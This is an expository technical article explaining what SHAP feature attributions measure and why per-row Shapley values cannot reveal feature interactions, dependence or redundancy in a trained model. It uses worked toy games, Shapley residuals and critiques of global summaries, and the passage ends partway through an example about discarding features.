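# Why local SHAP attributions do not explain feature dependencies, interactions and redundancy across a trained model

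## What a SHAP value is and which questions it was built to answer

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. It divides the difference between a single prediction and the model's average prediction among the inputs, giving each a positive or negative share. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced and named the method. Its arithmetic comes from cooperative game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to value a player's place in a game.

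The inputs to a model are its features. In a table of loan applicants (the dataset), each row is one applicant, and the features are columns such as age, income and number of open bank accounts. Another column holds the target, the value to predict, which here is whether the applicant defaulted. Training adjusts a function f until its outputs match the target column well. The function then stays fixed, and given one applicant's feature values x, it returns one number f(x), the prediction.

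A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, so the coefficient describes what the feature does. Most models in use today have no such coefficients. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that tree ensembles (which combine the outputs of many decision trees) and deep neural networks carry out so many operations that nobody can work out a feature's role by inspecting the parameters. These models need another way of assigning credit to features.

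### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of n players and a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every set S of players. Such a set is called a coalition, and v(S) is what its members can earn together without the other players. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees come to work. If the owner knows the profit for every possible combination of staff, how much of the full staff's profit should each employee get?

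The obvious unit of credit is the marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S, v(S with i) − v(S), which is the extra profit when i joins the people already at work. This number depends on S. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gives the example of a market in which some players own one right glove and others own one left glove. A pair sells for a dollar, and an unpaired glove is worthless. If R₁ and R₂ each own a right glove and L owns a left glove, L adds a dollar when a right glove is already there and nothing otherwise. R₁ adds a dollar only when L is there and R₂ is not.

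In Shapley's solution, the players arrive one at a time in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and each player's value is the average amount that player adds on arrival. Three players can arrive in six orders. L comes first in two of them and adds a dollar in the other four, so L's value is 2/3 of a dollar. R₁ adds a dollar only in the order L, R₁, R₂, so its value is 1/6 of a dollar, and R₂'s is the same. The three values sum to the one dollar the whole group can earn.

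For any number of players the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ ( s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and s is the number of players in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. Of the n! possible orders, s! arrangements of the players before i combine with (n − s − 1)! arrangements of the players after i.

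Many other averages are possible, and the case for this one rests on a uniqueness theorem. In *A value for n-person games* (1953), Shapley wanted game theory to be able to evaluate the prospect of having to play a game, and showed that only one way of doing so satisfies three axioms. Modern accounts, such as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), usually state four. Efficiency requires the players' values to add up to what the full group earns. Symmetry requires two players who add the same amount to every coalition to receive the same value. The dummy axiom gives nothing to a player who never adds anything. Additivity requires that when two games with the same players are merged by adding their payoffs, each player's value in the merged game is the sum of that player's values in the two original games.

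A short argument shows that only one rule satisfies all four axioms. For any group of players T, there is a simple game in which a coalition earns an amount c if it contains everyone in T, and zero otherwise. Players outside T never add anything, so the dummy axiom gives them zero. Players inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them an equal share of c. Every cooperative game is a sum of these simple games, with c positive in some and negative in others, so additivity determines the values for every game. The Shapley value can therefore also be read as splitting equally, among the members of each group, whatever the group earns only when all of them are present.

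### Turning a prediction into a game

To treat a model as a game, we need a value function that returns a number for any subset of the players, but a model takes a full row of feature values. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) used coalitional games to explain single classifications before SHAP existed. In Lundberg and Lee's version, the players are the features. A coalition S is a set of features treated as known, with the values they have in the row being explained, while the other features are treated as absent. Its worth, v(S), is the model's expected output given only the features in S. This is the average prediction when no features are known and f(x) when all of them are.

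Most models cannot run on a row with gaps, so the absent features need values. The marginal value function draws these values from the absent features' own distribution, ignoring the known features, while the conditional value function draws them from their distribution given the known features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares the two under the names "interventional" and "observational", which many papers use. The two functions agree when the features are independent and can lead to different SHAP values when they are not.

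A SHAP value is the Shapley value of a feature in this game. Efficiency now takes a concrete form. Game theorists set the worth of the empty coalition to zero, so for a model one first subtracts the average prediction, and what remains for the d features to share is the rest:

f(x) = average prediction + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets a share of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever other features are present, the feature's share must not fall. They showed that, for a given value function, SHAP values are the only additive shares with all three properties.

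For a linear model, the marginal value function gives each feature a SHAP value equal to its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. Chen and colleagues explain the row (1, 1, 1) for the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each feature averages zero. The prediction is 6, the average prediction is 0, and if the features are independent, the SHAP values are 1, 2 and 3.

### A game with two features

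*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses a model with two yes-or-no features, fever and cough, that can illustrate the averaging. The model gives a risk score of 80 to a patient with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average score is 20. The two features are also independent, so the marginal and conditional value functions give the same numbers here.

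Now take a patient who has both. Someone who knows only that the patient has a fever should expect a score of 40, because half of the feverish patients also cough. Knowing only about the cough gives 40 as well. Knowing both gives 80. There are two orders in which to reveal the features:

| Order | Credit to fever | Credit to cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first, then cough | 40 − 20 = 20 | 80 − 40 = 40 |
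| Cough first, then fever | 80 − 40 = 40 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 30 | 30 |

The average of 20 plus the two shares of 30 equals the prediction of 80. The other reading of the Shapley value gives the same shares. Knowing either symptom alone adds 20 points to the average and knowing both adds 60, so 20 of those points appear only when both are known. Each symptom's share is its own 20 points plus half of the joint 20. Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split.

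A second model in the same paper adds 10 points to the score of anyone with a cough, so the patient with both symptoms now scores 90 and the average is 25. By additivity, the extra term changes only cough's SHAP value, because the term depends on cough alone. The term is 10 for this patient and 5 on average, so cough's value rises by 5, from 30 to 35. Fever's value stays at 30, and 25 + 30 + 35 = 90.

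Marginal contributions can also be negative. Lundberg and Lee describe a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has exactly one of the two symptoms, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 when the patient has neither. Starting from no symptoms, the first symptom added raises the score by 5 and the second lowers it by 3, so each symptom's value, averaged over the two orders, is 1.

### Local and global

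Each of these SHAP values applies to one patient. In the first fever-and-cough model, a patient with a fever and no cough has a score of 0, which is 20 below the average. The same calculation gives fever +10 and cough −30. For a patient with neither symptom, both features get −10. The SHAP value of fever has therefore gone from 30 to 10 to −10 across patients, even though the model is the same.

A statement of this kind is local because it concerns one prediction. A global statement concerns the model over a whole population of inputs, for example that a mortality model relies more on age than on blood pressure. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) similarly distinguishes global methods, which summarise the impact of the features on the model as a whole, from local methods, which explain their impact on the prediction for a single sample.

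SHAP values are local because their value function contains the feature values of one row, not because they use the Shapley formula. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) recounts that statisticians had earlier applied the formula to linear regression. They set v(S) to the share of the target's variance that a regression on the features in S explains, so the resulting Shapley values describe a whole dataset.

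SHAP values show how much each feature contributes to the difference between the model's average output and its output for a particular input. An applicant whom a bank has refused a loan might want to know this. Computing the values by brute force requires evaluating v for all 2ᵈ coalitions of d features. For tree ensembles, Lundberg and colleagues found an algorithm that computes the exact values without listing the coalitions. It takes 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth ten over 100 features. That is fast enough for an analyst to compute SHAP values for every row of a dataset, which naturally leads to the question of what they reveal about the model in general.

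### Two questions about the whole model

Ittner, Bolikowski and colleagues (2021) observe in *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations* that SHAP's main purpose is to quantify local contributions. They name two global questions that data scientists also have.

One question is whether the model combines information from a group of features, so that each feature would matter less if the others were missing. A contribution that appears only when two or more features are available together is usually called synergy. The other question is which features are wholly or partly redundant with respect to the target, so that one could replace another with little or no loss of performance.

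Both questions differ from the loan applicant's in more than scale. They concern pairs and groups of features, whereas a SHAP value describes one feature. They also concern what would happen if a feature were removed. The question about replacement also involves the target, because performance means agreement with the target, while the value function behind a SHAP value contains only the model's outputs.

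Someone who wants to make a model smaller by dropping redundant features must avoid breaking up a group of features that are useful only together. An auditor may want to know whether a model has indirect access to a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, through other columns. To answer such questions, Ittner and colleagues propose splitting each feature's SHAP values over the whole dataset into synergistic, redundant and independent parts.

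### Dependence, interaction and redundancy

Much of the difficulty with these questions comes from three notions that are easy to run together.

Two features are dependent if knowing one changes the probabilities for the other. For example, a child's age and height are dependent because knowing that a child is ten rules out most heights. Dependence is a statistical relation between features in the data, so it holds even if a model uses neither feature.

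Interaction is a property of a function. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) starts from additive models, which are sums of functions of one feature each, such as g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂). An interaction is whatever such a sum cannot express. For example, latitude and longitude interact when the output is ground elevation, because nobody could assign a number to each latitude and each longitude so that the two always add up to the elevation where they cross. If an additive model has two yes-or-no features, switching one on has the same effect whether the other is on or off. In the first fever-and-cough model, a cough adds 80 points for a patient with a fever and nothing for a patient without one, so the features interact.

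Redundancy is an overlap in what two features contribute, and its extent depends on whether we consider the data, a particular trained model, or retraining. The standard example is a dataset that records the same distance in kilometres and in miles. The two columns are completely redundant in the data, because each determines the other. They may not be redundant at all in a particular trained model. If the model uses only the kilometres, the miles column contributes nothing to its output, and deleting the kilometres would ruin its predictions. However, a new model trained on the miles alone could do just as well.

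Interaction and dependence can each occur without the other. Fever and cough in the toy model interact although they are statistically independent. Age and height are dependent, but a linear model that adds a multiple of one to a multiple of the other contains no interaction. Two features can be redundant for predicting the target only if they are dependent. König and colleagues show that when two features are independent, the best predictor using both explains at least as much of the target's variance as the sum of what each explains alone, so their contributions do not overlap. But dependence does not guarantee redundancy. Suppose the target is how far a child's height lies above or below the average for that age. Age alone is useless for predicting it and height alone is a poor guide, but together they determine it exactly, as the child's height minus the average height for the child's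 age. That formula is additive, so the synergy comes from the dependence between age and height, without any interaction.

These effects occur together in real datasets. König and colleagues predict house prices from longitude, latitude and proximity to the ocean. Longitude and latitude are each of limited use alone but become highly predictive in combination with the remaining features. This is an interaction, since the two coordinates together give the exact location. Proximity to the ocean is useful on its own, but the coordinates can replace it because they determine the distance to the ocean.

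## What one number per feature leaves out

The SHAP values for one of these houses would not show that longitude and latitude are useful mainly in combination. One reason is that SHAP gives only d numbers for a game among d features, which has 2ᵈ coalition values. If we subtract the average prediction from all of them, the empty coalition is worth zero and the other 2ᵈ − 1 values can be anything, so the possible games form a space of 2ᵈ − 1 dimensions, as *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) notes. SHAP therefore reduces seven numbers to three when there are three features, and 1,048,575 to twenty when there are twenty.

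The Shapley formula is linear in the coalition values, and with two or more features there are more coalition values than SHAP values. Infinitely many games therefore produce any given list of SHAP values.

Models can produce all of these games. Suppose the features are independent and each averages zero. A term such as 2x₂x₃ then adds nothing to v(S) unless S contains both features, because an unknown factor averages out to zero. For a row without zeros, a sum of such products with suitable coefficients can produce any game.

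It remains to say what distinguishes games with the same SHAP values. Such games differ in how much each group earns only when all its members are present, an amount that the Shapley value splits equally among them. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, write the SHAP value of feature i in this form:

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

Here fᵢ is what the feature contributes alone, fᵢⱼ is what it and feature j contribute only as a pair, and so on up to the full set. A feature that contributes 1 alone gets the same φᵢ as a feature whose only contribution is a half share in a joint contribution of 2. So a SHAP value does not show whether a feature acts alone or through interactions, and a feature can even get a value of zero while taking part in several interactions of opposite sign that cancel out. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*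 (2026) also treats it as settled that individual Shapley values are not enough to assess synergies or redundancies among a game's players.

### Three functions

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, compare the functions x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with independent features that average zero. Both functions predict 3. Their coalition values are:

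| Known features | v for x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | v for x₁ + 2x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂ | 2 | 1 |
| x₁, x₃ | 2 | 1 |
| x₂, x₃ | 2 | 2 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 3 | 3 |

In the first function, every feature adds 1 whenever it joins, so the SHAP values are (1, 1, 1). In the second, x₁ again always adds 1, while x₂ adds 2 if x₃ is already known and nothing otherwise. Since x₃ comes before x₂ in half of all orders, x₂ adds 1 on average, and so does x₃. The SHAP values are therefore also (1, 1, 1).

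But the functions behave differently. Raising x₂ from 1 to 2 takes the first prediction to 4 and the second to 5. Setting x₂ to zero lowers the first to 2 and the second to 1. Setting x₃ to zero as well lowers the first by another 1 and leaves the second unchanged. So in the second function, but not the first, x₃ matters less when x₂ is zero. A data scientist looking for features that a model uses in combination needs to find this difference, but any procedure that uses only the SHAP values for this row must give the same answer for both functions.

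A feature's contributions can also cancel. Kumar and colleagues imagine an admissions rule with the score g + d − 2gd, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 depending on the department. The rule admits applicants whose score is above zero, which happens when g and d have different signs. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average score is 0. For an applicant with g = 1 and d = 1, knowing either the gender or the department alone raises the expected score to 1, but the actual score is 0. Each feature therefore adds 1 when it comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second, so both have a SHAP value of zero.

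The same calculation for all four kinds of applicant gives:

| g | d | Score | Decision | SHAP value of gender | SHAP value of department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | reject | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | admit | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | admit | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −4 | reject | −2 | −2 |

In the department with d = 1, gender gets zero for every applicant, although the rule admits all the men there and nobody else. An auditor who looked only at that department would miss the discrimination, but one who also looked at the other department would see values of 2 and −2 for gender. The zeros also depend on the choice to explain the score. If we explain the decision instead, coded as 1 for admission and 0 for rejection, gender and department each get −¼ for the first applicant in the table. The example shows that a zero does not prove a feature is irrelevant, but it does not show that everyone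 using SHAP would miss this rule.

In their 2020 critique, Kumar and colleagues give another example, the product of d independent features that each average zero. If any factor is unknown, the expected product is zero, so only the full coalition can have a nonzero value and every feature gets f(x)/d. For the product x₁x₂ at the input (0.1, 30), the prediction is 3 and both features get 1.5, even though x₁ is close to its average and x₂ is far from it.

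The equal split is defensible, since neither factor changes the product without the other. But an additive function in which each feature contributes 1.5 alone would get the same two numbers, so a reader can't tell from them that all of the credit in the product is joint.

### Games without cooperation

In the game for x₁ + x₂ + x₃, each coalition is worth exactly what its members are worth separately:

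v(S) = sum of v({i}) over the members i of S

Game theorists call such a game inessential because the players gain nothing by cooperating. Its d single-player values are also its Shapley values, and they determine the whole table, so SHAP loses no information about the game. Every list of SHAP values corresponds to exactly one inessential game, and anyone who reads the values as separate effects implicitly assumes that this is the model's game.

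Kumar and colleagues propose Shapley residuals to measure how far this assumption fails for each feature. They build on a construction from Stern and Tettenhorst's *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017).

Each coalition S corresponds to a corner of a hypercube, labeled with its value v(S). Each edge connects two coalitions that differ by one feature and is labeled with that feature's marginal contribution, which is the value with the feature minus the value without it. For three features, the hypercube is an ordinary cube with twelve edges, four for each feature.

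Suppose we keep the differences on feature i's own edges and set all the others to zero. The resulting numbers are the edge differences of some game only if i adds the same amount to every coalition. This is because, in any game, the differences along every path from the empty corner to the full one add up to the same total, and with the other edges at zero, that total is what i adds at the point where it joins. Stern and Tettenhorst prove that every feature meets this condition exactly when the game is inessential.

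If no game matches exactly, vᵢ is the game whose edge differences give the smallest sum of squared errors. Stern and Tettenhorst show that the games vᵢ for all features add up to v, and that the worth of the full coalition in vᵢ is the Shapley value of i. Subtracting the edge differences of vᵢ from the numbers on the cube's edges leaves the Shapley residual of i, a vector with one entry per edge.

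We can work through the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃ by hand. Since x₁ adds 1 everywhere, we can leave it out and use a square whose corners have the values 0, 0, 0 and 2. For x₂, the closest game assigns 0 to the empty coalition, 0.5 to x₂ alone, −0.5 to x₃ alone and 1 to the pair. The pair's value is the SHAP value of x₂.

| Edge | Contribution of x₂ | Difference in the closest game | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
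| none → x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| none → x₃ | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₂ → both | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| x₃ → both | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The length of this residual (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 1. In any two-feature game, the length is half the gap between the feature's two contributions. In the admissions rule, gender contributes 1 or −1 for the first applicant, so its residual also has length 1, although its SHAP value is zero.

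If a feature's residual is zero, the feature adds the same amount to every coalition for this row. If the residuals of a set of features sum to zero, the set as a whole adds the same amount whichever outside features are known, but its members may still interact with each other. On the full cube for x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the residuals of x₂ and x₃ are nonzero but sum to zero, so x₂ and x₃ interact with each other but not with x₁.

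These facts are about the game for one row, so drawing conclusions about the model from them requires more care. Kumar and colleagues prove that if a model is the sum of a function of the features in a set and a function of the remaining features, the marginal value function gives that set a residual of zero on every row. A nonzero residual under this value function therefore proves that the model contains an interaction. However, an interaction can still leave a zero residual on a single row. At the input (1, 0, 0), the term 2x₂x₃ contributes nothing to any coalition and all the residuals are zero, although the function still contains the interaction. With the conditional value function, dependence in the data can also produce nonzero residuals.

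### Residuals in trained models

Kumar and colleagues tried the method on a dataset of 20,560 measurements from an office, used to predict whether the room is occupied. They trained a decision tree of depth three on 75% of the data, using only the light level and the hour. Its AUC was 0.991, where 1 means perfect separation of occupied from empty. They then computed SHAP values and residuals for 1,000 test rows, filling in absent features from 50 background rows.

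A group of rows with mid-range light levels had near-zero SHAP values for light but large residuals. In one of them, the hour is 10 and the light level is 320. The average predicted probability of occupancy is 0.24. Knowing the light level alone raises it to 0.40, knowing the hour alone gives 0.25, and knowing both gives 0.01. Light therefore adds 0.16 if it is considered first and subtracts 0.24 if it is considered second, which averages to −0.04. Once the hour is known, light lowers the probability from 0.25 to 0.01, but someone who saw only the −0.04 would probably conclude that light hardly mattered.

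A further experiment uses a survival model trained on 9,932 health-survey records with seven variables, including age, sex and blood pressure. The SHAP values show that high blood pressure raises predicted mortality and that being male raises it at every age. The residuals for blood pressure are large among middle-aged people, whatever their blood pressure, and the residuals for sex are large among middle-aged men. Kumar and colleagues suggest that age, sex and blood pressure may interact in the model for this group.

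The other is a random forest that uses 1994 census data on 48,842 people to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It reached an AUC of 0.857. Sex had SHAP values close to zero for both men and women. Its residuals were low for essentially all men, but among women almost only for those living with a husband. The model apparently combines sex with marital status in a more complicated way for women.

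The office example is the most convincing of these because it has only two features, so the interacting partner is obvious and readers can check the arithmetic. In the larger models, the length of a residual shows that a feature interacts with something but doesn't identify what. The suggested partners come from looking at plots, and the experiments don't independently test whether they are right. Interaction indices are a more direct way to find partners because they score pairs and larger groups of features.

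Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that their exact method needs every coalition value, which restricts it to about 20 to 30 features. At that size, the vectors already have between a million and a billion entries. They have not tested whether residuals help people make better decisions, and they warn that practitioners may misread residuals, as they already misread SHAP values. They intend a residual to be a warning attached to a SHAP value, not an explanation on its own.

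### Whether the loss matters

SHAP values discard information needed to tell which features a model uses in combination. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ have the same SHAP values, but only the second uses x₂ and x₃ in combination. Without such an example, the count at the start of this section is a weak objection, because any summary loses information. The mean of a thousand incomes discards almost everything about them, which is no fault if the mean is what somebody wanted.

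In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove something similar for questions about changing one feature, such as whether raising an applicant's credit score would raise the prediction. Their theorem covers methods, including SHAP, whose shares add up to the prediction minus the average prediction and which treat each feature of an additive model separately. If the possible models are as flexible as ordinary neural networks, nobody can use these shares to answer such questions better than random guessing, because there are always pairs of models with the same shares but very different behaviour near the input.

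This is a worst-case result. A way of interpreting the attributions succeeds only if it works for every model in the class, and the models on which it fails may look nothing like trained ones. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average over polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets. The theorem does not apply to linear models. For other models, they recommend stating the question precisely and evaluating the model many times on changed inputs.

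*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares a feature's effect when it alone takes the row's value with its effect when all the other features do too. Each feature then gets a label, such as "standalone" (the two effects are about equal), "amplified" (the other features strengthen the effect) or "reversed" (they change its sign). In models trained on real datasets, two features with almost the same SHAP value had different labels in 45–57% of cases. The exact share depends on how large Oh requires an effect or a difference to be before it counts, but the result suggests that features with almost the same SHAP value often act differently in trained models.

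A more detailed summary of the same game would not show which features could replace one another, because even the full table of coalition values contains only this model's outputs and not the target.

### Models that are nearly additive

The best defence of SHAP is that many models may contain little interaction for it to leave out. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model is additive, SHAP values with the marginal value function recover its one-feature functions exactly, even when the features are dependent. In their test on an additive model of commuting data, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's own curve.

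Some evidence suggests that models of tabular data come close to this. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (Cheon, Joo and Lee, 2026) develops a type of model that splits exactly into main effects (functions of one feature), pair effects and a remainder that involves three or more features. Across 35 regression tasks, main effects accounted for a median of 95% of the variance of the predictions, and the remainder for a median of 0.8%.

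But a small share of the variance can matter a lot for accuracy. When Cheon and colleagues dropped the remainder, the test error rose by a median of 4.1%, and by 252% to 1,981% on four tasks. An accurate model's errors are small compared with the spread of its predictions, so a part that hardly affects the spread can still be large relative to the errors. For house prices around Seattle, main and pair effects together reproduced 99.4% of the variance of the predictions. The typical error was about $100,000 for the full model, $104,000 without the remainder and $125,000 with main effects alone. An additive summary of that model gives a fair general picture of what drives prices but leaves out interactions that make the predictions more accurate.

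*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) reports that main and pair effects together reproduce most of the variation in the predictions of four model families, with an R² above 0.8 on every dataset it covers. But SHAP adds half of each pair effect to each of the two features' values instead of keeping it separate.

Enouen and Liu (2025) turn the defence into a test in *InstaSHAP*. They recommend training an additive model on the same data and trusting SHAP only if the additive model does about as well as the original. On hourly bike rentals, an additive model had a normalised squared error of 17.4%, against 6.59% for a neural network. Allowing some interactions reduced the error to 6.23%. One important interaction is between the hour and whether it is a working day, since people ride at different times on weekends. On photographs of 200 bird species, an additive model that looked at image patches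 separately reached 33.2% accuracy, against 65.0% for the network it imitated. Enouen and Liu acknowledge that a better additive design might narrow this gap.

Equal accuracy is not conclusive either, because two equally accurate models can compute different functions. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the degree of interaction in several classifiers on four datasets. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training examples, tended to be less accurate than an additive model but had a very high degree of interaction. Judging by accuracy alone, one would wrongly conclude that SHAP values are adequate for this classifier. It would be safer to fit the additive model to the classifier's own predictions, which Enouen and Liu give as an alternative form of their test.

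## Whether many local explanations add up to a global one

Comparing SHAP values across many rows may recover some of the structure that a single row hides. For example, the functions x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ have the same SHAP values at (1, 1, 1), but at (1, 2, 1) the first has the values (1, 2, 1) and the second has (1, 2, 2). In the second function, the SHAP value of x₃ has doubled although x₃ itself has not changed, which could not happen in an additive model.

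### The case for pooling

Lundberg and colleagues argue that, for tree ensembles, an explanation of a single row can stay closer to the model than a summary of the whole model can, and that pooling many such explanations keeps this advantage. Their main example is a model trained on 79 features of 14,407 people from an American health survey of the early 1970s to predict the risk of death over the following twenty years. They display the model's pooled SHAP values in three ways.

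The simplest display is a ranking. For each feature, one takes the SHAP value in every row, drops the sign and averages:

mean absolute SHAP of feature j = (1/n) Σ |φⱼ(row k)|

where the sum runs over all n rows. Without this step, positive and negative values would tend to cancel. In a linear model with the marginal value function, every feature's signed values average exactly zero, whatever its coefficient. *φ-Table* (2025) describes a ranking by attribution magnitude as still the common format for reporting global SHAP results.

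A summary plot keeps the individual values. Each feature has a row of dots, one per person, and each dot's position shows that person's SHAP value for the feature. In the mortality model, many medical tests have long tails to the right. These tests hardly matter for most people but greatly raise the predicted risk for a few, so they can rank low on average.

A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. For systolic blood pressure, the plot reproduces the known point at which risk begins to climb. People with a reading of 180 get quite different SHAP values, because high blood pressure raises the model's predicted risk more in younger people. Lundberg and colleagues interpret this vertical spread as a sign of interaction.

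### What vertical spread can show

We can see why by comparing the first fever-and-cough model with an additive one. The first model gives 80 points to patients with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else, while the additive model gives 40 points for each symptom. As before, the four kinds of patient are equally common.

| Patient | SHAP value of fever, first model | SHAP value of fever, additive model |
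|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 30 | 20 |
| Fever only | 10 | 20 |
| Cough only | −30 | −20 |
| Neither | −10 | −20 |

Fever has a mean absolute SHAP value of 20 in both models, and by symmetry so does cough. The ranking is therefore the same for a model that uses the symptoms only in combination and a model that never combines them. The difference is visible in a dependence plot, where all patients with a fever lie at 20 in the additive model, but some lie at 30 and others at 10 in the model that combines the symptoms.

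Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that, with the marginal value function, a model is additive exactly when each feature's SHAP value depends only on that feature, so that no dependence plot has any vertical spread. They also prove an approximate version for a group of similar rows. If the variance remaining in each feature's SHAP value, given that feature's value, is on average at most ε, then some additive model matches the original on those rows with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features.

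Spread among the dots shows that a feature interacts with another, but not which one. Analysts usually look for the other feature by colouring the dots according to a candidate, as Lundberg and colleagues did with age, but this can miss patterns. In their mortality model, the gap in risk between men and women is widest at about age 60, which became clear only when they computed SHAP interaction values. These values assign separate scores to pairs of features.

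The slope of a dependence plot is also easy to misread. Among patients without a cough, the score is 0 with or without a fever, but the SHAP value of fever is −10 for those without a fever and 10 for those with one. The SHAP value of cough falls from −10 to −30 between the same two groups, which cancels the rise. The plot for fever does not include that fall, so a reader could conclude that a fever raises these patients' scores by 20.

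Günther and colleagues found a more serious case in a model that predicts heart disease. Among the 50 patients most similar to a particular patient, the SHAP values for age seemed to rise with age. Yet when they raised that patient's age alone, the predicted risk went down. They recommend varying the feature for every patient in the group and drawing the largest and smallest changes as a band around the plot. If the band is wide, the plot does not reliably show how the model responds to the feature.

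*CLE-SH* (2024) reviewed medical papers that use SHAP and found that 81.8% included no dependence plot.

### What the ranking leaves out

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, tested how much the ranking depends on the choice of the mean. They trained one model to predict income from the same 1994 census data that Kumar and colleagues used, known as the Adult dataset. They trained another on NHANES, a long-running health survey, to predict the risk of death. They then ranked the features of each model by four statistics:

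- the mean absolute SHAP value
- the range, from the lowest SHAP value to the highest
- the typical range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th
- the share of people for whom the feature has one of the three largest absolute SHAP values

The rankings disagreed. In the income model, capital loss came eighth by the mean but second by the range, because a few people had extreme values. Capital gain came third by the mean and had a higher mean than weekly working hours (0.73 versus 0.43), but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours. In the mortality model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white count also had a large typical range, which suggests that it matters for more people.

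These extra statistics describe each feature better, but they don't show how features relate. If we shuffle one feature's SHAP values among the rows, its mean, range and typical range stay the same. The fourth statistic compares features within a row, but it doesn't record which features reach the top three together.

The loss is easy to see in the model x₁ + x₂, where each feature is 1 in half of the rows and −1 in the other half. With the marginal value function, each SHAP value equals the feature's own value, so the mean absolute SHAP is 1 for both features. This holds however the two columns are related:

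| The two columns | Predictions | Mean absolute SHAP | What could replace what |
|---|---|---|---|
| always equal | 2 or −2 | 1 and 1 | 2x₁ or 2x₂ gives the same output |
| independent | 2, 0 or −2 | 1 and 1 | neither feature can replace the other |
| always opposite | always 0 | 1 and 1 | a constant gives the same output |

The complete table of SHAP values still distinguishes the three cases, because the two columns are identical in the first, unrelated in the second and mirror images in the third. Averaging each column separately discards this information, whereas the method of Ittner and colleagues compares whole columns.

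When features are strongly correlated, retraining the model can also change their ranking. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, report this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their example, a credit model uses two correlated features, income and debt-to-income ratio. Over 20 training runs that differ only in the random seed, income can rank first in about half and the debt-to-income ratio in the other half.

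If two features are so alike that training can favour either, some equally good models rely more on the first and others more on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one model to the next, and a fixed ranking has to be wrong about some models or treat the features as tied. Caraker and colleagues prove that no importance measure can avoid this. They recommend averaging the SHAP results of at least 25 models and accepting ties. This makes the ranking stable, but a tie does not show that one feature could replace the other, since two unrelated features can be equally important.

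### Dropping features with near-zero values

Analysts often use the ranking to decide which features to discard. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, ask whether this is safe. They call a feature safe to discard if the other features are enough to reproduce the model's output.

Even if a feature's SHAP value is exactly zero at every data point, the function may still depend on that feature. In one counterexample, a function of two features clearly varies with the first, but the data points all lie on a ring and the first feature's SHAP value is zero at each of them.

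For a smaller example that can be checked by hand, suppose the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are equally common and the model is x₁(1 − 4x₂²). The output equals x₁ at all four points, and the average prediction is 0.

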